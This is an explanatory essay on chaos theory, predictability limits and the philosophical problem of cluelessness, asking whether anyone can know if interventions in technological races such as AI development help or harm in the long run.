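# Chaos and the Long-Run Effects of Interventions in Technological Races

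## What chaos is and why it raises a question about technological races

A technological race is a contest in which several actors try to develop a technology first and each responds to the others' progress. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the hydrogen bomb, and companies and governments are now racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). An intervention is an action meant to change the course or outcome of such a race, such as a law, a research grant or a new laboratory. The sign of an intervention is positive if its total effect is good compared with not intervening, and negative if it is bad.

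Suppose a foundation worried about advanced AI has enough money to start a laboratory with strict safety rules. The laboratory might develop safety methods that its rivals copy. It might also alarm those rivals into moving faster, or train engineers who later leave to start a less careful competitor. Which of these happens could depend on details that nobody at the foundation can foresee, such as who accepts a job offer or which week a rival releases a product, so the foundation cannot tell whether starting the laboratory would help.

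In a mathematically chaotic system, differences too small to measure grow until they determine what happens, and better measurement extends reliable prediction only a little. Whether technological races behave this way is a separate question of fact. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggested only that societies plausibly show both chaotic and non-chaotic behavior (*Chaos in Humans*, 2023). The mathematics comes first here because people often draw conclusions from it that do not follow.

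### Lorenz's rounding accident

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a simplified weather model with 12 variables on an early computer. To look at one stretch of simulated weather more closely, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. About an hour later, the computer had simulated some two months of weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints Lorenz's explanation that the computer calculated with more digits than it printed, so the numbers he typed in were rounded. In an example from Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the machine had held .506127 and Lorenz typed .506.

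In that model, differences doubled about every four days, which explains what Lorenz saw. The gap between .506127 and .506 is roughly one four-thousandth of the number. Twelve doublings take 48 days and multiply the gap by 4,096, making it about as large as the number itself. Lorenz saw the last resemblance between the two runs disappear somewhere in the second month.

Lorenz found sensitive dependence, which means that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later. Chaos is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives a simple example of sensitive dependence without chaos. If two slightly different numbers are repeatedly multiplied by 1.1, the gap between them grows exponentially, but both numbers head towards infinity. A chaotic system is deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one possible future. Its states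 also stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. Because of those bounds, paths that spread apart must fold back into the same limited region, which Motter and Campbell compare to kneading dough. Two specks of flour that start side by side can end up anywhere in the lump, though the lump stays the same size.

Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the main candidates. Working scientists mostly rely on a number called the Lyapunov exponent.

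### The predictability horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which neighboring paths separate. If two copies of a system start a very small distance δ apart, the distance between them after time t is about δe^(λt). The copies converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. *Lyapunov exponents*, a course note from UC Santa Cruz, defines chaos as bounded motion with at least one positive exponent.

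Now let δ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the starting state, and let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Setting the grown error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani point out in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* that the horizon depends only weakly on the initial error, because the dependence is logarithmic, so the horizon is determined mostly by λ, a property of the system. Each tenfold gain in precision extends the horizon by the same fixed amount of time, but is usually much harder to achieve than the last. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a forecaster of unlimited intelligence would face the same limit, because it would still have to start from imperfect measurements.

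Lorenz gave figures for the real atmosphere, taken from computer simulations, in a 1972 talk, *Predictability*. The talk's subtitle, about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas, gave the "butterfly effect" its name. Small errors in the coarse structure of the weather, the features that ordinary observing stations pick up, double in about three days, so λ is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by about ln(1,000) / 0.23, or 30 days, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by about 60.

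Even this is too optimistic, because errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. After a day or so, they are large enough to cause errors in the coarse structure, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Halving the error in the fine detail, which Lorenz called a formidable task, would therefore extend the forecast by hours at most. He concluded that hopes of predicting two weeks or more ahead were "greatly diminished".

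Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the ceiling with an idealized case. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Observations are perfect, the boxes are the only source of error, and forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds only three and a half days, because errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds half of that. The total is (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × 7, which never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes become. This limits prediction much more than the chaos of the simple formula, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. Palmer adds that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property.

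The two-week figure began as a rough estimate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from a first-generation model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 days in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to work backwards from the recorded weather for dates throughout 2020 and find the starting state that would have given the best forecast. Starting from these states reduced average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill up to 33 days.

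No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the search used the weather it was supposed to predict. There are other reasons for caution. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, so a good part of the tuning probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. Machine-learning models may also miss the fast-growing errors. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. The small-scale errors grew back rapidly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a later paper by Selz and Craig, still reports from conventional simulations that tiny disturbances reach even the largest scales after about two weeks. Two weeks remains the best working figure for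 how far ahead weather can be predicted, though it looks less like a fundamental limit than it did ten years ago.

Two refinements matter more than the exact number of days when applying these ideas to human affairs. The first concerns the forecaster's model. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* describes a test on the logistic map, a one-line equation that turns each value x into αx(1 − x), where α is a constant, and that behaves chaotically for some values of α. Better starting data extended the forecast without limit when the equation was exact, but when the equation was slightly wrong, better data eventually stopped helping. Forecasters of an AI race lack the good equations that weather forecasters have, so more facts about the present may help them less than the formula implies.

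The other refinement is more encouraging. When a system has fast and slow parts, a single λ can understate how far ahead the slow parts can be predicted. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, coupled a fast and a slow version of a small chaotic model that Lorenz had published in 1963. Separately, the two versions had exponents of about 12 and 0.9. The coupled system had an exponent of 11.5, so by the formula prediction should have failed almost at once. But the errors in the fast part soon reached their maximum size and stopped mattering, and from then on the errors in the slow part grew at roughly their own slow rate. This is why forecasters can predict a storm system days ahead even though they lose track of its clouds within hours.

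Averages can also remain predictable for longer than details. Lorenz thought weekly rainfall might be predictable further ahead than daily weather, and Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often reliable even when predictions of individual events are not. In some systems, however, they note that the statistics themselves shift unpredictably or depend on where the system started. A race that happens once, under changing conditions, could well be such a system.

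### Chaos, randomness, path dependence and sign

Writers on this subject tend to confuse four things, two of which are chaos and randomness. In a random process, the same state can lead to more than one next state, while in a chaotic process it can lead to only one. Lorenz's computer would have repeated its first run exactly if he had typed in all the digits. An observer with limited instruments may be unable to tell the two apart, and the difference often has little practical importance for someone planning an intervention. But better measurement can lengthen a forecast of a chaotic system, if only a little, while no measurement of the present can reveal the result of a truly random event.

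A process is path dependent if its final state depends on early events, whether or not the process is chaotic. David's *Path dependence* (2007) includes the Pólya urn among its formal models. An urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls can eventually settle anywhere between zero and one, and the first few draws have most of the influence on where it settles. After a thousand draws, the next ten hardly change the share. The urn therefore becomes more predictable as it goes on, whereas a chaotic system stays about as hard to forecast in its thousandth year as in its first. A path-dependent race may have an early period when small pushes affect the outcome and a later one when they do not.

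In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis compare three explanations of VHS's victory over Beta as the format for home video. The formats may have been equally good, in which case the accident that decided between them did no harm. Beta may have been better in ways that nobody could have known when buyers were choosing. Or buyers may have had enough information to see that Beta was better and still failed to coordinate on it. Only the last of these is a mistake that someone could have avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are hard to establish. So the lasting effects of an early event are not evidence that anyone could have steered the outcome.

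Uncertainty about the direction of an action's effect, or its sign, is different from unpredictability, and either can occur without the other. Someone who weights a die towards six cannot predict the next throw but knows that the weight makes a six more likely. Conversely, the foundation might be quite sure that a certain law would delay every AI company by a year but have no idea whether the delay would be good, even though nothing in this case is chaotic. Proving that races are chaotic, or that they are orderly, would therefore not settle whether we can know the signs of interventions.

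### Expected value and the four views

Knowing which way an action pushes means knowing whether it raises or lowers expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a race that ends well is worth 100 and one that ends badly is worth 0. If the new laboratory raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to 52%, it raises the expected value from 50 to 52, so it has a positive sign in expectation.

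Funding the laboratory may still do harm. Even with the laboratory, the race ends badly 48 times in 100, and in some of those cases it might have ended well if the foundation had kept its money. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, calls one act objectively better than another if its actual consequences are better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher given what the agent believes when choosing. Only the subjective judgment can guide a decision, because the agent doesn't know the actual consequences before acting.

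Both judgments are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the laboratory opens and the race goes well, this does not show that the laboratory helped, because the race might have gone better without it, and we can never observe that alternative. Lorenz likewise pointed out that if we disturb the atmosphere, we never learn what it would have done undisturbed. Meteorologists get around this by running a simulation twice with slightly different starting values. The foundation has no simulation it could trust as much, so its 52 and its 50 have to come from judgment, and the four views disagree about what that judgment can support.

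The first view is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel out in expectation and the foreseeable effects determine whether an intervention is good. Lorenz remarked that a butterfly can prevent a tornado as well as cause one. The second view is that most interventions in a race have strong considerations on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which leaves their sign (whether they help or harm overall) indeterminate. Defenders of the third view reply that some outcomes, such as human extinction, last so long that an action which clearly changes their probability has a stable sign whatever its other effects. The fourth view is that an actor doesn't need long-range forecasts if they take small steps, observe the results and correct course before errors grow large.

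## First view: unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation

The first view grew out of a dispute about consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their consequences are. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the theory cannot guide anyone, because people can foresee hardly any of the consequences of their acts. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if Richard had killed her too.

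Angie is not unusual. A hundred generations back, Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must appear in it many times. Shiller concludes that most people of that time with any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler. On average, one change to who exists in a generation also leads to at least two in the next and four in the one after.

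Lenman took this to mean that the effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of an action's total effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* apply the argument to Hitler. On this reasoning, starting the Holocaust changed who existed from then on, so if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly. We do know that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

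Consequentialists could accept the ignorance, since a theory can be true even if nobody can tell which acts it recommends, as Joe Slater notes in *The Journal of Ethics* (2026). But that doesn't help a foundation decide how to award a grant. Giving up consequentialism wouldn't help much either, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves argues in *Cluelessness*.

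### Helping someone across the road

Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across a road. For the rest of the day, both of them get to places at slightly different times, and they speed up or delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child then grows up, and everything that child does is partly a result of the stop. An email from the foundation that keeps an engineer at work for ten extra minutes would have similar effects.

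Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that the good and bad surprises don't balance out over time. Suppose each surprise adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability. After n surprises, the total is on average about 0.8√n away from zero, which is 80 units after 10,000 surprises and 800 after a million. If helping the woman is worth one unit and 10,000 surprises follow, the chance that helping turns out better than walking on is about 50.4%. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another.

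Her reply to Lenman is about expected value. Suppose that helping the woman might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century and walking on might not. There is a matching story in which walking on leads to the dictator and helping does not, and nothing makes one story more plausible than the other. Let each have probability p, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the futures with and without the dictator. The two stories together then contribute

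p(V₁ − V₂) + p(V₂ − V₁) = 0

to the difference in expected value between the two acts. The same holds for every other pair of matching stories, which leaves only the foreseeable effects. Helping is worth one unit in expectation, although it is little better than a coin toss whether it will turn out for the best. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness: we don't know the distant effects, and nothing suggests that they favor one option over the other.

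### Tornadoes and a one-line map

Lorenz made a parallel point about the weather in 1972. He argued that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to cause a tornado, so can all its other flaps, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the actions of more powerful creatures such as people. He then added that a flap can prevent a tornado as well as cause one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events happen.

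The logistic map, with its constant set to 4, shows how this can happen. The rule turns each number x into 4x(1 − x), so a run that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.994. If a second run starts at 0.300001, the gap between the runs roughly doubles at each step on average, though it sometimes shrinks. Twenty doublings multiply the initial gap by about a million, so by step 20 the gap should be about as large as the numbers themselves.

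| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Effect of the nudge on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | raises |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | lowers |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | lowers |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | lowers |
| 21 | 0.219 | 0.128 | lowers |
| 22 | 0.685 | 0.447 | lowers |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.989 | raises |
| 24 | 0.472 | 0.045 | lowers |
| 25 | 0.997 | 0.171 | lowers |
| 26 | 0.013 | 0.567 | raises |
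| 27 | 0.050 | 0.982 | raises |
| 28 | 0.188 | 0.071 | lowers |
| 29 | 0.612 | 0.264 | lowers |

Whether the nudge raises or lowers x depends on the step. Suppose any value above 0.9 counts as a storm. From step 20 to step 29, the original run has storms at steps 20 and 25, and the nudged run has them at steps 23 and 27. The nudge has prevented two storms and caused two others.

Over a very long run, about 20% of steps are storms and the average value of x is 1/2. *Linear response, susceptibility and resonances in chaotic toy models* explains that in chaotic systems of this type, such averages are the same for almost every starting point. A run that starts at exactly 0.75, for example, is an exception because it stays there forever, but a starting point picked at random has no real chance of being such a point.

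### Changing the rule

The nudge changed only the starting point, but changing the rule itself can shift the average. If the constant is 3.83 instead of 4, almost every run settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, whose average is 0.539. The climate also depends on conditions that people can change. Adding greenhouse gases to the air makes the average year warmer, even though nobody can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day in 2060.

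Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, uses the example of a Galton board, in which balls fall through rows of pegs, bounce left or right at each row and collect in bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict the path of a single ball, but many balls together form a bell shape directly below the point of release. Moving that point to the left moves the bell left too. A law that changes every AI company's incentives for a decade might be like moving the release point, while hiring someone on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday is more like a single bounce.

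This comparison assumes that averages respond to a change in an orderly way, which isn't true of some chaotic systems. Physicists say a system has linear response if its long-run averages change smoothly with small changes in its rule, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems* (2018) defines this condition formally as the average having a derivative with respect to the parameter being changed.

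*On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (2016) describes the logistic map as a standard example of the failure of linear response. For the chaotic values of the constant that the paper studies, a graph of how often the map visits each value has infinitely many spikes. Later spikes are smaller, but a small change in the constant moves them further, and the movement grows faster than the spikes shrink, so the graph does not change smoothly. Even if the average rises after one small change in the constant, it may not rise after the next.

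Large populations can smooth this out. *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems* (2019) examines systems made of many logistic maps, each with its own constant. Averages over the whole collection respond smoothly if the constants are smoothly distributed. If they are not, the response can remain erratic even with infinitely many maps. An economy of millions of firms might meet this condition. A race among a handful of laboratories, each with its own peculiarities, seems less likely to, so a slightly stricter law might not have a slightly larger effect.

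### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that Greaves's own example fails her condition for simple cluelessness. Someone who helps the old woman across the road is more likely to be friends with her in five years, or to fall in love with her son, than someone who walks on. Some unforeseen effects are therefore more likely under one act than the other, which the condition rules out. He proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

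Friederich also tries to explain why so many cases pass this test, using a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is insensitive if it would still hold in somewhat different circumstances, and sensitive if small changes would break it. Insensitive links are common. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the color of the bulb, and smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and histories. For an example of a sensitive link, suppose the stop at the road alters the traffic, and two people meet because of it and have a son, Max. The stop helped bring Max into existence, but only because an enormous number of other things also happened exactly as they did. Simple cluelessness typically comes from sensitive links like this one.

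Friederich offers a counterexample to his own generalization. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. She has no reason to prefer either road. Her choice determines whether she catches the boat, and it would do so in almost any circumstances, so the link is insensitive, but her cluelessness is still simple. Friederich considers the case somewhat artificial because Alice must lack even the faintest clue, such as the smell of the sea. A foundation choosing between two equally impressive candidates to run its laboratory could come close to her position. The choice might matter a great deal, for reasons that would hold in many circumstances, and the foundation might have no evidence about which candidate is better.

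The fork suggests that balanced evidence makes cluelessness simple, and that sensitive links matter because they usually produce this balance. Friederich also argues for ignoring sensitive effects because it would be arbitrary to call the stop "the" cause of Max when countless other events were equally necessary. This seems weaker than the argument from expected value. If Alice knew that stopping to help would lead to the birth of a dictator, the other necessary conditions would hardly excuse her.

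Even that knowledge might be useless. Hájek imagines that arriving at a pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a future full of saints, and arriving at 18 milliseconds to one full of tyrants. If God revealed this to someone on the way there, it would not help, because nobody can control their arrival that precisely. Similarly, the foundation can decide whether to fund a laboratory but cannot control exactly when each employee arrives.

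### A race is run only once

Lorenz's tornadoes and the storms in the map balance out over many repetitions, but a race to develop a technology happens only once. Someone whose act made the race go badly may take little comfort in knowing that the same act would have done no harm on average over a thousand races.

But people accept judgments about single gambles all the time. Hájek describes a psychopath who is thinking of connecting a doomsday device to a coin, so that heads kills billions and tails kills nobody. There will be only one toss, and nobody can say what would happen if he went ahead. We still don't need to imagine a long series of tosses to see that connecting the device is plainly wrong, because it creates a 50% chance of catastrophe.

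An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that expected value was never meant to pick out the act most likely to be best. In a type of case it borrows from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a safe policy is worth 90, while one of two risky policies is worth 100 and the other 0, but nobody knows which is which. The safe policy is certainly not the best of the three, but it is the sensible choice because each risky policy has an expected value of only 50. More generally, the essay argues that any other identifiable choice that could be expected to do better would have the higher expected value.

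The same essay answers Lenman's complaint that the foreseeable reasons for an act are negligible beside its unforeseeable effects. It argues that saving a life has the value of one life, and that this matters no less because millions of other lives also depend on the act in ways nobody can foresee. This reply works as long as the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation.

Lenman also called it sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from ignorance like one that comes from knowing that nothing important will happen. The essay agrees that the two cases differ, but argues that the difference lies in the attitudes we should have toward them. It imagines a box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. Anyone holding the box should be deeply troubled and badly want to know more, even if opening it and leaving it shut have the same expected value.

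The difference can also affect what people should do. Suppose that opening the box is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, relative to leaving it shut. Opening it blindly has an expected value of zero. Someone who could first find out which kind of box it was would open it only if it was the good kind. That strategy has an expected value of 50, so the information is worth 50. If the box were known to do nothing, information about it would be worthless. The foundation should therefore spend money to learn about large effects when it can, but it can't learn about effects that depend on which second a car crosses a junction.

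Shiller goes further, arguing that most of our acts barely change the probabilities of the outcomes we care about. He measures an act's effect by adding up the sizes of the changes in each outcome's probability and dividing by two, so raising a coin's chance of landing heads from 50% to 60% counts as a shift of 0.1. Buying one brand of cereal instead of another would matter enormously if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not if it shifted it by 10⁻²⁰. Shiller thinks the tiny figure is closer to the truth if many events are truly a matter of chance. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card is likely to be on top after a fair shuffle. Similarly, chance events in the generations between Richard and Hitler may have left someone like Hitler no more likely because of Richard's mercy, even though that mercy made Hitler himself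 possible.

This argument assumes that chance is a real feature of the world, which Shiller admits is uncertain, and that later events thoroughly randomize the outcome. The second assumption may fail for path-dependent processes. In the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black, the share of red balls settles at 1/2 on average. Adding an extra red ball before the first draw permanently raises that average to 2/3, and adding a black one lowers it to 1/3. But if the person adding the ball can't see its color and each color is equally likely, the average over both cases is still 1/2. Greaves's argument therefore holds even when Shiller's does not, as long as the probabilities are equal.

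### Why the probabilities should be equal

Lenman rejected this last step. Treating two possibilities as equally likely because we have no evidence either way relies on the principle of indifference, which can lead to contradictions because it does not specify how to divide up the possibilities. *Cluelessness* gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. Knowing nothing about its color, we might divide the possibilities into red and not red and conclude that the probability of red is 1/2. Or we might list n possible colors and conclude that it is 1/n.

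Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only its most general form. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should surely think heads and tails equally likely, and doctors who interpret medical trials often start from similar assumptions. Her road example also doesn't require choosing how to divide the possibilities, because every story about helping has an exact counterpart about not helping. She concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies.

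Other defenses of the principle make weaker claims. Elinor Mason argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot make practical decisions without it, so giving it up would mean giving up rationality as a whole. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, tries to rescue it by replacing exact probabilities with comparisons of confidence. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that someone who says the child you save might be the ancestor of a future Hitler has given no reason against saving the child unless they can show that saving it makes such a person more likely.

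Chaos itself may offer a better justification. Hájek doubts that the principle of indifference works even in Greaves's simple cases, and prefers to start with physical chances. A small change in the force of a spin can change whether a wheel with alternating red and black sectors stops on red, but the chance of red hardly depends on who spins it. Similarly, suppose we know only that a run of the logistic map starts somewhere near 0.3. After enough steps, the possible values spread out into the same distribution whether or not someone nudged the start, so the expected difference between a nudged run and an ordinary one shrinks towards zero. This conclusion depends on how the map works as well as on our ignorance about it.

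Extending the argument to a race would require evidence that the race mixes small differences as thoroughly as the map does. Without it, the first view has to rely on the symmetry between Greaves's matching stories. That symmetry is very hard to doubt for accidents of timing and conception. It would be strange, for example, to turn down a good grant because it might lead to the birth of a tyrant.

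### Systematic effects

The symmetry disappears when we have reason to expect an effect from one option and not from the other. The foundation's laboratory might alarm rivals into moving faster, and there is no equally plausible way that not starting a laboratory would alarm them. The same is true of its other likely effects on rivals and engineers. Under Greaves's definition, an effect is foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than another act does, even if it remains unlikely. Such effects go into the calculation instead of canceling out.

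Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple cluelessness and complex cluelessness (where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them) fails. That seems too strong for an act whose only distant effects come from shifting traffic by a few seconds. But it is a fair warning about interventions in a race, because people choose them for their influence on how rivals, governments and engineers behave. Under the first view, the foundation can ignore its effects on which children its employees will have. It still has to compare the value of better safety methods with the danger of a faster race, and canceling out the unforeseeable effects does not determine how much weight each deserves.

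## Second view: the sign of most interventions is indeterminate

Greaves calls the remaining problem complex cluelessness, and Friederich quotes her three conditions for it. The problem arises when we have reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be, as a rule, much better than those of another, we also have reasons to expect the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. An effect can be unforeseeable in Greaves's sense even if we can describe it.

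Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Trials measure how many children the nets save, but saving children may also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect of a change in population could be bigger than the benefit to the children.

The foundation's laboratory also meets all three conditions, since rivals might either copy its safety methods or speed up. The problem remains even if the foundation leans slightly towards opening the laboratory. Friederich points out that the reasons on each side don't have to balance exactly, because the problem is that nobody knows how to weigh them.

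### Several robust causes at once

Complex cluelessness typically comes from insensitive causes, which would have much the same effect if circumstances were somewhat different. Their combined effect may be hard to predict even if the effect of each one is fairly predictable. Friederich thinks efforts to improve the distant future are especially prone to this problem, because they can only work through long chains of such causes, and almost every link also affects something else.

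His main case is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The research could help in six steps:

1. Scientists learn whether the method is feasible.
2. They tell policymakers that it is an option.
3. Governments draw up concrete plans.
4. They put the plans into effect by releasing aerosols, which are tiny particles, into the stratosphere.
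5. The aerosols deflect some of the sun's radiation.
6. Temperatures end up lower than they would otherwise have been.

But the research could also lead to more warming overall, because policymakers who regard geoengineering as a real option may try less hard to cut emissions. Later, the aerosols would change rainfall as well as temperature. Both side effects could well occur in a wide range of circumstances, just as the cooling would. Adding up all these effects is extremely difficult, and a small trial might not help, because even a trial could weaken the will to reduce emissions.

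Charities with a track record are easier to judge. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined four ways bed nets might do harm, including insecticide resistance in mosquitoes and damage to local markets for nets, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich therefore thinks complex cluelessness is manageable for such charities. But he finds it surprisingly hard to name an effort to prevent a global catastrophe that could not backfire, and gives examples of efforts that could, involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI.

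His argument shows why the sign of an intervention can be hard to know, but opposing causes can differ greatly in strength. If geoengineering research led to a degree of cooling and at most a tenth of a degree of extra warming, the net effect would clearly be cooling. The sign is indeterminate only if our estimates of the opposing effects are too rough to tell which is larger.

### The argument from unawareness

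Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our estimates are always that rough when we try to count every consequence. He made the case in a sequence of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 in a summary called *Cluelessness*, the same title as Greaves's paper. His argument concerns impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. It starts from unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having thought of them only coarsely. "A rogue AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of possible futures, some far worse than others.

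Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, quotes the three premises of the argument.

The normative premise is that an impartial altruist who prefers one act to another must be able to argue that it has a higher expected value in a broad sense, not just that it seems like a good idea. Roughly, they must expect that an idealized version of themselves, who could add up every consequence, would rate it higher.

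According to the conceptual premise, people with a coarse enough understanding of the consequences cannot meet this standard. They have no grounds for expecting their idealized self to rate one act as better than, worse than or equal to the other, so the two acts are incomparable. Assigning each act an exact expected value would be arbitrary, as would forcing a best guess about which is better.

The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two acts is this coarse. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

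DiGiovanni accepts that there are reasons to fund a laboratory, but denies that the balance of reasons favors either funding it or not. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still be guided by honesty, compassion or concern for those close to them, even if they have no idea which of their acts make the universe better.

He gives two reasons for the empirical premise. The first is that we know little about the mechanisms involved. Someone eating a sandwich is unaware of many things, but they have enough understanding and experience of sandwiches to be confident that this one won't kill them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how superintelligent AI would develop, or of what a civilization spread across many stars would value. Even events five or ten years away may be this hard to foresee if AI brings about a century's worth of change in that time.

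This view also rests on a history of sign flips, in which a new consideration reversed the estimated sign of an act. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. The value of science would probably not have occurred to them, and they might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. DiGiovanni adds more recent cases, such as telling people that farm animals are intelligent. This seems likely to reduce suffering, until one considers that people may switch from eating a few clever animals to eating many small ones. If we keep discovering such considerations, they will reverse many of our present estimates.

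This second ground seems weaker than the first. A list of sign flips shows that they happen but not how often, because it leaves out the estimates that survived. The essayist Brian Tomasik has suggested that an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and philosophical reflection would have done good by today's standards. DiGiovanni replies that this would have been a success on the scale of two centuries of human life, and that the distant future may depend on quite different things. That reply is fair, but it also limits the argument, because a foundation that only wanted to prevent a war over AI in the next decade would face less unawareness than one that wanted to improve the whole future. DiGiovanni would still expect a fast race to be confusing even over a decade.

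The argument also explains why the first view cannot be extended to everything we have overlooked. We can't assume that the considerations we haven't thought of are as likely to favor the laboratory as to count against it, and so cancel out. If the foundation discovers an unexpected reason against the laboratory, that is some evidence about what else it has missed, but it is unclear what the evidence shows. There may be more bad news to come, or the foundation may have found the worst of it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the remaining unknowns balanced exactly after every such discovery. Accidents of timing don't have this problem, because each is still matched by an equally plausible accident in the other direction.

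### Expected value as an interval

DiGiovanni represents this kind of ignorance with an imprecise expected value, which is an interval instead of a single number. Suppose again that a race that ends well is worth 100, one that ends badly is worth 0, and the chance of a good ending without the laboratory is 50%. With the laboratory, the chance ranges from 47% to 55% across reasonable ways of weighing the evidence. The laboratory's expected value compared with doing nothing is then [−3, +5].

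The evidence doesn't single out any number in the interval, so there is no right number for the foundation to find by thinking harder. The laboratory is better than a guaranteed loss of 4 and worse than a guaranteed gain of 6, but it cannot be ranked against doing nothing, which is worth 0.

Now suppose a donor promises an extra benefit worth 1 if the laboratory opens. The laboratory is then worth [−2, +6], which still includes zero, so the foundation still can't rank opening it against doing nothing. If the two options had been equally good rather than incomparable, the extra 1 would have made opening the laboratory better.

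Philosophers call the set of all reasonable probability functions a representor. DiGiovanni uses the maximality rule, under which one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. An act can meet this condition even if the two acts' intervals of expected value overlap. For example, the laboratory's interval is [−2, +6] with the donor's gift and [−3, +5] without it, but the laboratory with the gift is better because the gift adds 1 to the expected value on every function.

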